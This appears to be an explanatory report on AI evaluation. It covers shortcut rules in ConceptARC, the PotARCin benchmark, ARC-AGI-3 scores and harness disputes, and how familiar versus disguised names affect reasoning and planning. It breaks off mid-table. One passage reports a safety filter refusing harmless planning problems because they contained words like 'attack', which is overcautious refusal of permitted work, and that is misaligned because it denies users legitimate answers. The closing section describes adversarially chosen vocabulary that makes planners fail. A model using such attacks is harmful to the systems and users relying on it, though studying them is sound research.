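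For o3 and Gemini, a little over 27% of the correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The figure for people is probably a bit low because nearly a fifth of their rules were missing or unclear. It is 9% when only their classifiable rules are counted.

An incorrect rule can produce a correct grid by luck. In one task, the only two plausible answers were a light-blue line along the top and one down the right side, so a solver who had misunderstood the rule would still be right about half the time.

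o3's lead over people disappears if only correct grids with an intended rule count. Its score with Python then drops from 75.6% to 55%. The score for people drops from 73% to somewhere between 54% and 68%, depending on what their unclear rules were, and is most likely near the top of that range.

The difference between o3 and Claude also shrinks when their stated rules are compared instead of their grids. Over all their answers, right or wrong, both stated the intended rule on about 57% of the tasks, even though o3 got 21 percentage points more of the grids right. Claude lost about four of those points to formatting. Someone comparing only the scores would infer a large gap in reasoning that is almost absent from the stated rules. Three repeat runs on 48 of the tasks, without Python, gave a similar result, with intended rules in 60% of o3's answers and 59% of Claude's. Individual answers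 were much less stable than these totals, as a model's rule for a given task fell into the same class in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

The models relied on unintended rules most often in tasks about overlapping shapes, where the solver has to see that one shape lies underneath another. When the grids were given as text, 71% of the models' correct rules for these tasks were unintended. In one such rule, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the box around it. That rule would also have worked on the other two test grids that go with the same examples, so more testing of the same kind would not have exposed it. People mostly mentioned objects and shapes in their rules, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

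### Why image scores understate competence

When the tasks were presented as images, grid accuracy understated how well the models understood them. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks but got only 29.2% of the grids right. The figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The gap was widest for Gemini, at 23.5% and 5.8%.

Much of the loss came from misreading the picture. The team found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size, a misplaced object or a misread colour, in 49% of the o3 answers they could assess, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

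In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) used ARC-AGI-1 tasks to test finding a rule separately from applying it. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini to work out each rule from either images or text, then apply it to grids written as text. The models' accuracy was about three percentage points higher when they had seen the examples as images. But it fell by 7 to 21 points when they had to apply the rule to images too.

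The two studies differ on whether images help models find the rule. In the ConceptARC study, o3 stated the intended rule less often with images than with text (40% against 57%). Zhang and colleagues' models saw the examples again as text before answering, which may have let them correct a slightly mistaken rule. Both studies still find that images hurt performance much more when a model has to produce the grid.

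How much misreading positions in images matters depends on the agent's job. An agent that receives web pages as text doesn't have this problem, so its score on image-based puzzles would understate its competence. But misreading positions is a real weakness in an agent that has to click the right spot on a screenshot.

### PotARCin: using the same rule in other ways

*PotARCin*, which some of the same researchers published in September 2026, tests whether newer models can reuse a rule they have inferred. It draws on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model sees a task's usual examples and then has to use the rule in five ways. For the invented puzzle in which the largest object turns red, they would be:

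- Definition: write a program that turns the largest object red in any grid.
- Classification: judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule.
- Generation: make up a new pair that follows it.
- Editing: repair a pair in which, say, the second-largest object has turned red.
- Inversion: given an output with a red cross and a blue bar, work out an input that leads to it.

Software generates the new examples and checks the answers, so the scoring does not depend on how anyone interprets a stated rule. A model passes a task only if it succeeds at all five uses. The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks to see how the models do beyond the public ones.

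| Model | Correct grid, public tasks | All five uses, public tasks | Correct grid, new tasks | All five uses, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Kimi K2.5 had the fewest correct grids on the public tasks, 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models passed about the same number of tasks on a broader test of the same rules. So the usual ARC score can rank models differently than a broader test does.

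The large drops from grids to all five uses occur partly because a model has to succeed five times. A model that succeeds at each use 85% of the time, independently, succeeds at all five only 44% of the time. GPT-5.4's success rates for the five uses multiply to 34%, so its 46.6% is higher than it would be if its failures were independent.

The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks that it had passed. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked for five different uses, compared with 20.2% when asked for the same use five times. Most of the failures in this small sample therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeated questions of one kind would also have revealed.

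Better evidence comes from the tasks for which a model had written a correct program and so had evidently found the rule. On the public tasks of this kind, GPT-5.4 misjudged only 3% of the ready-made pairs, but it failed to create a valid pair of its own 18% of the time and to work backwards from an output 13% of the time. *PotARCin* slightly overstates such failures when it describes them as models contradicting their own rule, because each question came in a fresh conversation and the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its program.

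The researchers did not run a formal human study of the five uses, so it is also unclear how well people would do. For the new tasks, they checked only that at least one colleague could produce the correct grid. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so their results may understate their abilities.

### Objections to the ConceptARC findings

A few examples never establish which rule is right, so it seems harsh to penalize a solver for using an unintended rule that fits all of them. Beger and colleagues agree that such rules are not errors. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that reproduce wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks and found that people adopt such rules too.

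Of the human errors that a program could reproduce, 1.7% matched a program that fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The share was 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, though on a different set of tasks. Programs that fitted only some of the examples were much more common, at 21% for people and 40% for Qwen.

The objection is a fair defence of the score, but it gives less support for using the score to predict performance at work, which depends on how the solver handles new cases. Suppose a shop refunds damaged goods, and the damaged goods in an agent's three examples all came from one warehouse. The rule "refund anything from that warehouse" fits the examples, but an agent following it would refuse a refund to the next customer whose cup arrives broken from somewhere else.

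An agent handling real refunds, though, would know that damage, unlike a warehouse, is a normal reason for a refund. Solvers can't use such knowledge to choose between rules that fit a grid puzzle, so models may take fewer shortcuts at work than they do on ConceptARC.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because people saw pictures and the models got digits. Beger and colleagues concede that people might also have used number patterns if given digits, but nobody has tested this.

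A stated rule may also not show how the model found its answer. The team compared the rules with their accompanying grids and found that the two matched in more than 90% of cases in every setting they checked. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but a model could still find an answer in one way and describe another that leads to the same grid.

One way to avoid this problem is to change something that should not affect the intended rule. In a preliminary test on the public ARC evaluation tasks, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves the underlying picture unchanged. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. So the model depended on the digits to some extent, perhaps because it used their order or had been trained on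 puzzles in that format. The drop may also have occurred because language models process rows of punctuation less accurately.

### Newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study date from 2025, and newer models get more of the grids right. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and 79.0% for Google's Gemma-4-31B on the original tasks as text, both above the 73.0% for people. But neither Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues nor Beger and colleagues classified the rules that newer models stated, so it is unknown whether unintended rules have become rarer.

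Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen's internal activity after it had read the examples for different tasks. In 73% of comparisons, two tasks that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two tasks that required different operations (chance would give 50%). Most of this effect remained when the compared grids looked alike. Qwen therefore seems to represent operations in a general way, but the researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

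They also generated 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. Qwen got 63.5% of these grids right, down from 86.7% on the original tasks. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks no harder, so the drop may mean that Qwen had trained on the original ones, which have been public since 2023.

If Qwen's success on each task had been all or nothing, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the tasks and none on the rest. Instead, it solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks and all ten on only 23%. Rules that work only on some inputs would produce this pattern, and so would mistakes in applying a correct rule. Either would be a problem for an agent that has to handle many similar cases. The original ConceptARC shows much less of this inconsistency because it has only three test grids for each rule.

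## The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026: from below 1% to nearly 100%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 87.6% of the grids right when researchers tested it on public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. It scored 0.5% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed an OpenAI model at 100%. Part of this increase came from better models, and the rest came from letting models remember what they had already worked out.

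### How the games work

The 64-by-64 grid uses up to 16 colours, and the player has at most seven actions (five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell). Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the public game cd82, the player gets no instructions and has to discover that one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

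The 135 games fall into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 "semi-private" games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models, and another 55 that it keeps for its competition. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable, and the Foundation's documents contradict each other about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder and models are expected to do better on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the semi-private games (7.8%) than on the public ones (13.3%).

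### How the scoring works

About ten members of the public tried each game once. The Foundation's baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. To score an AI system on a level, the Foundation divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The final score is the average over all games.

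Suppose an agent takes twice as many actions as the baseline and gets stuck on the fourth of five levels.

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 10% for the game. Without squaring, it would score 20%. An agent can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score very low.

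A system that needs fewer actions than the baseline can earn extra credit for a level, up to a cap. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the cap as 115% in its text, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The formula is apparently a mistake, because ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also caps a level's score at 115%.

Because of the extra credit, a system can score 100% without matching people on every level. In a five-level game, an agent that scores 115% on each of the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% overall.

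The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, and the player finished every level in only 145 of them (42%). All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 12 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

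### Scores below 1% in March

At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.5% by completing the first level of four games at human pace and no levels in the other 51.

A much simpler system, StochasticGoose, had done better the year before, although on different games. It won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of them as possible to find a winning combination. This method would be of little use for real work such as repairing software.

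Companies were already paying for coding agents to do that, and the Foundation's paper cites a physicist's report that an automated system built on reasoning models had discovered a new result in quantum physics. A company's code is unfamiliar to an agent that opens it for the first time, so a manager who took the 0.5% score as a forecast for any unfamiliar setting would have wrongly expected agents to be helpless with it.

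The mismatch persisted in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Of all the ARC results, these early ARC-AGI-3 scores most clearly understated what agents could do.

The designers can reply that the games were never meant to measure such work, since they remove the knowledge and most of the feedback that coding agents rely on. On that view, the 0.5% score may have accurately measured how well models learned unfamiliar rules from scratch. The score still poorly predicted what the models could do for a customer.

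### How the models failed

The ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 replays to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 played so badly. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The Foundation wrote a winning strategy for each public game, asked the same companies' coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings.

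In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to solve the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by the sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two to copy the pattern, and scored 0%.

Models could go wrong even after a correct start. In a game about mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 identified the mirror effect by step 4 and passed the first level. On the second, it found at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but its reasoning kept returning to the possibility that this was some familiar game.

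ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to commit confidently to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any theory. An agent with the first problem might process fifty refunds under a misread policy, and an agent with the second might fail to complete any refunds. The scores reflect almost none of this difference, so the replays would be more useful to someone choosing between the two models.

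### What happened when models could remember

Some of these failures may have been due more to the test than to the models. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving the model with only a record of its recent moves and some brief notes. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had to "figure out the game anew" with every action.

A player in that position might work out on one move that a key rotates the container so that it can face the paint, then see on the next only that it had pressed the key. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material (a process called compaction) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 38.3%. These two changes also cut the text the model produced to a sixth, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first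 level on the official leaderboard.

This kind of forgetting may well explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions. Better memory would help Opus 4.7 less, since it already held on to its theories too long. But OpenAI reported this comparison for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so it isn't clear how much either older model would have improved.

Other groups went much further and built whole agent systems around existing models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has a model play "like physicists". The model first decides which patches of colour count as objects and what properties they have. It then writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan the next moves.

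Schema scored 99% on the public games with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are slightly inflated because when a game scored below 80, the team replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and its own agent system, AVO. The system keeps a lasting record of what it has tried and learned, and a supervisor program redirects the agent when it repeats itself without making progress. It finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5 was about 30%, but that test used the semi-private games and a different reasoning setting, so NVIDIA rightly warns against crediting AVO with the whole 70-point difference.

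NVIDIA first used AVO for a real engineering job, speeding up some of the low-level code that runs AI models on its chips. Over seven days, the system explored more than 500 ideas and produced code up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own standard library. NVIDIA then connected the same agent to the games through a new interface. This supports the Foundation's claim that its games and real work make some of the same demands, at least when an agent can test each attempt and measure the result.

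It doesn't show that a score on the games predicts such work. The engineering came first, and anyone can study the public games while designing an interface for them. The Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves, to illustrate that a public score proves very little.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September the Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two setups. The "standard" harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own tools to preserve private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The Foundation published the results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

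| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points under the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Using the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Extra reasoning helps a lot when a model has to rebuild its understanding on every move, but less when it retains that understanding between moves.

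Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored under a different harness, which implied a nearly thirteenfold improvement. The Next Web made the same comparison, but later pointed out that the harnesses were different.

That is still a large improvement. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, before the Foundation introduced the adapter, and the Foundation credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 turned some games into algebra and solved five that no model had solved before. Astra went further, inventing a compact shorthand for each game's rules and current state. Such shorthand is especially useful under the standard harness, where a model can carry ideas from one move to the next only through its notes.

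Later models continued the pattern. The table's harness results for the last three models come from Faisal, except for Fable 5.2's second figure, which comes from ARC Prize's list. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness there, but it is very unlikely to be the standard one.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
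| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard column shows that models improved a great deal even without help from memory, but it doesn't show why. Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, a practice the Foundation warned about when it launched the test, or the models may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general. The April change in scoring, which replaced the second-best human with the median, accounts for only about half a percentage point of the rise.

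### The dispute over harnesses

The Foundation originally refused to use any special harness for its official scores because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. People tested at its centre get no briefing or tools, and it wanted to test AI systems under the same conditions.

Its main evidence came from an experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model search its record of past moves with Python code. On a variant of the game TR87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

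The Foundation concludes that gains on games the builders have seen do not carry over to new ones. Its example, TR87, fits that conclusion poorly because it isn't one of the three games the Foundation lists as available to the researchers. If they hadn't seen it, the harness scored 97.1% on a new game.

The zero on BP35 is harder to dismiss. Only 2 of 14 people finished that game, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels, so an ordinary player can handle its opening. A harness can therefore help enormously on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another, but two games are too few to show which is more common. The 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, which rules out two simple explanations for its low scores.

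OpenAI objects more specifically that the test discards a model's private reasoning after every move. It trains its models to keep this reasoning during a long task, and ChatGPT and Codex also keep it, so the test measures a set-up that users of those products never encounter. Unlike the Duke harness or Schema, the two settings OpenAI switched on contain nothing designed for the games.

Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons less even, but found this acceptable if the Foundation reports the settings and the cost. The Foundation now publishes both kinds of result and labels them separately.

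### Which score to use for prediction

For someone who plans to use Codex as OpenAI sells it, the adapter score is more relevant, because it comes from a similar set-up. The standard score is also useful, because some companies build their own software on top of a model and don't preserve its reasoning between steps. An agent built that way may well forget things at work as it does in the games. OpenAI advises developers against its older interface for this reason, and says it has seen the same mistake in other public benchmarks. A score from a harness written for the games, like Schema's, is the least informative about other work, since much of the skill may lie in the harness.

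The test setup can change which model looks best. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness but loses by about two with the adapter. A buyer who saw only one of these results could confidently pick either model, depending on which result it was.

With the adapter, the leading models also score so close to 100% that the games barely distinguish them, even if their work still differs. ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models, including some that the older puzzles don't. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they score 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The list mixes harnesses, which may account for some of that gap, but probably not for all 70 points. Exploring and planning over many moves seems to require an ability that solving a static grid does not. If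 that ability also matters in long jobs, ARC-AGI-3 should predict performance on them better than ARC-AGI-2 does. Comparing these two models on real tasks would be a simple way to test this.

### Did real work improve as fast as the score?

Part of the rise can't reflect better performance in real work. When OpenAI's July experiment tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, the model stayed the same, and people using it in ChatGPT or Codex already had both settings, so nothing improved for them. The same is true of the 37-point gap between Astra's two September results. Any real improvement must come from changes between models, which the standard harness measures more fairly.

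GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from a range of professions, would allow a direct comparison between those changes and performance on paid work. But OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra when it announced the 99.9% score, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. The omission matters more than usual because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic descriptions of the games, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called the robustness of this ability the key question. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and the best performance where answers can be checked. He made this forecast on the day the results came out.

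Faisal reports that the Foundation, in its December results, linked the games to mathematics, citing OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It argued that such work draws on the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Scores on the games and achievements in mathematics did rise within the same year. But mathematicians can check proofs, and Marcus, too, expected models to do well at work that can be checked. GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture while scoring 7.8% on the games, so high scores came too late to predict that discovery.

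## The same problem with and without familiar meaning

Researchers can measure how much familiar meaning matters by changing what a problem's words or pictures stand for while keeping its rules and solution the same. A solver relying only on the rules should do equally well on both versions.

The argument against ARC scores depends most on whether removing familiar meaning affects all solvers alike. A test without meaning would still rank AI models correctly if every model lost a tenth of its score, but the ranking could be badly wrong if some lost nothing and others lost nearly everything.

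Other experiments change only the presentation, for example by turning pictures into text. A blue square and the digit 1 are equally meaningless, so a solver that does better with digits isn't using any knowledge of the world.

### A video game without familiar pictures

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. Players knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys. The team redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout, its rules or the shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version online.

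| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Meanings swapped | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | about 20 minutes | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players who see a key and a door can guess most of the plan before trying anything.

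Players were even slower when the pictures' meanings were swapped than when they were removed. In the swapped version, the creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and a ladder looked like fire, so players had to unlearn what the pictures suggested.

Visual clutter in the redrawn games probably doesn't explain why people slowed down. To test this, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program, which had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, on a simpler game with similar changes. Removing the meaning made no significant difference to the program's performance.

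The version with plain blocks is the closest to an ARC puzzle because it removes familiar things, but the objects stay visible and those of the same kind still look alike. People took 2.4 times as long to finish it as the original. Hiding where the objects were hurt performance more, and it removed the sort of core knowledge that ARC's designers chose to keep. Dubey and colleagues conclude that this general knowledge matters more than specific facts, such as that keys open doors. That supports the designers' choice of what to keep, although what they removed also had a large effect.

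Familiar meaning can also stop people from exploring. In another of the team's games, a robot shared the screen with a princess, and rewards were in hidden places. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

A similar experiment showed that an AI model uses such meanings too. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a model that interprets images selects which past experiences a learning agent trains on again. The researchers changed only the pictures this model saw, for instance by drawing keys as lava or replacing every object with an abstract pattern. The agent's own view of the game stayed the same, but it learned more slowly and succeeded less often, so the image model must have been using prior knowledge of keys and doors.

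### The Wason card task

The best-known test of this kind in psychology uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Peter Wason, who devised the task in the 1960s, asked people which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Typically about one person in ten gets this right.

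In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tested the same problem with a drinking-age rule. Their cards showed a drink on one side and the drinker's age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Given the cards "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16", almost three quarters of their students correctly chose "beer" and "16", but no student solved the abstract version.

The two versions have the same logical form, but in the bar version people take the rule as given and look for someone breaking it, whereas in the letter version they have to find out whether the rule is true. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether this difference or the familiar setting matters more, and some familiar settings that involve no permission or duty help very little. The Wason task shows that content can greatly affect reasoning, but it's less clear that familiarity alone is the cause.

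Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) that language models, too, reasoned more accurately when a problem's content agreed with ordinary knowledge. Both people and models tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is true. For example, "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds convincing but isn't valid, since the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers. The models in that study are now several generations old.

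### One planning problem in two wordings

Blocksworld is a standard planning task in which a hand moves one block at a time to build a required stack. In Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated English words replace the names of the actions and facts. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) give problems in both wordings in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. Here is one of the problems, slightly shortened.

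| | Ordinary wording | Mystery wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The blue block is on the orange block | Object b craves object c |
| | The orange block is on the table | Planet object c |
| | Nothing is on the blue block | Province object b |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | The orange block is on the blue block | Object c craves object b |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
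| Step 2 | Put blue down | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

Both prompts state the rules in full. In the ordinary version, the hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. In the Mystery version, "attack" requires Province, Planet and Harmony to be true, then makes all three false and Pain true. Both versions have the same four-step solution, but a reader who knows about blocks can picture the first and has to keep track of which conditions are true after each step in the second.

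Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 test problems in either wording, in about a quarter of a second each, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. The language models of September 2024 depended heavily on familiar names. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary models, solved 62.6% of the problems with the usual names and 0.8% of the Mystery versions. No ordinary model reached 5% on Mystery.

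OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 97.8% and 52.8% on the first two versions. It scored 37.3% on a third version that used random strings as names, but that prompt was also worded more formally, which may account for some of the difference. On problems about moving packages between cities, its score fell from 94% to 52% when the names changed, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

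Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a dictionary that explained, for example, that "harmony" meant an empty hand. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the Mystery problems, against about 35% of the ordinary ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems, and its safety filter flagged the content as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words such as "attack" and "pain". If so, its failure had nothing to do with planning.

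At that time, a model's score on one version poorly predicted its score on the other. This was to be expected, because nearly all the Mystery scores were close to zero and so differed little between models.

### A smaller gap in stronger models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder problems. Its 360 new tasks covered eight areas, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and transport. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the 2024 test. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced every action, fact and object name.

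| Model | Solved with real names | Solved with random strings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, lost the smallest share of its solved tasks when random strings replaced the names. It still solved almost as many as Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner that solved 234 tasks in either version. But GPT-5, which solved many more ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about twice as large a share without the names, so strength isn't the only factor. The way a developer trains its models may matter too.

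The models rank in the same order in both columns, so their scores on the tasks without meaning would have correctly predicted their ranking on the tasks with meaning. This is some of the best evidence in favour of abstract tests, and it counts against the argument's fourth premise, that systems with higher abstract scores may not be better in other respects. However, it comes from only six models, and the two sets of tasks differed only in the names used, while real work differs from a grid puzzle in many more ways.

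Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised areas from their structure, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, and could then have used what it remembered about them. But this probably doesn't explain how well it did, because the disguise lowered the number of tasks it solved by seven both in those areas (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

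Gemini 3.1 Pro still reasoned at much greater length without the names, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000 tokens. A score that counts only solved tasks doesn't reflect the extra tokens, which would matter to a company paying for each one.

Weaker models still solve far fewer problems when familiar names are replaced. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. The model solved 67.5% with all the original names, 47.5% with half of them and 40.0% with none. It never declined to answer, but it proposed more malformed or illegal moves as names were replaced. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the overall decline is plausible.

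Some researchers think that problems without familiar meaning test the wrong thing. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) keeps the real action names on the grounds that replacing them would test symbol manipulation, whereas the claims at issue concern planning in natural language. Critics of ARC make essentially the same complaint. Keeping the names is reasonable for a benchmark meant to represent natural-language planning, but the results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest that in recent models, symbol manipulation and natural-language planning improve together.

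### When familiar words mislead

Words with the wrong associations can hurt performance more than words with no associations, as they did for Dubey's players. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) compared random English words with names that another model had learned to choose because they caused failures. These are DeepSeek-R1's success rates when it had to write the whole plan at once.

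| Task | Real names | Random words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
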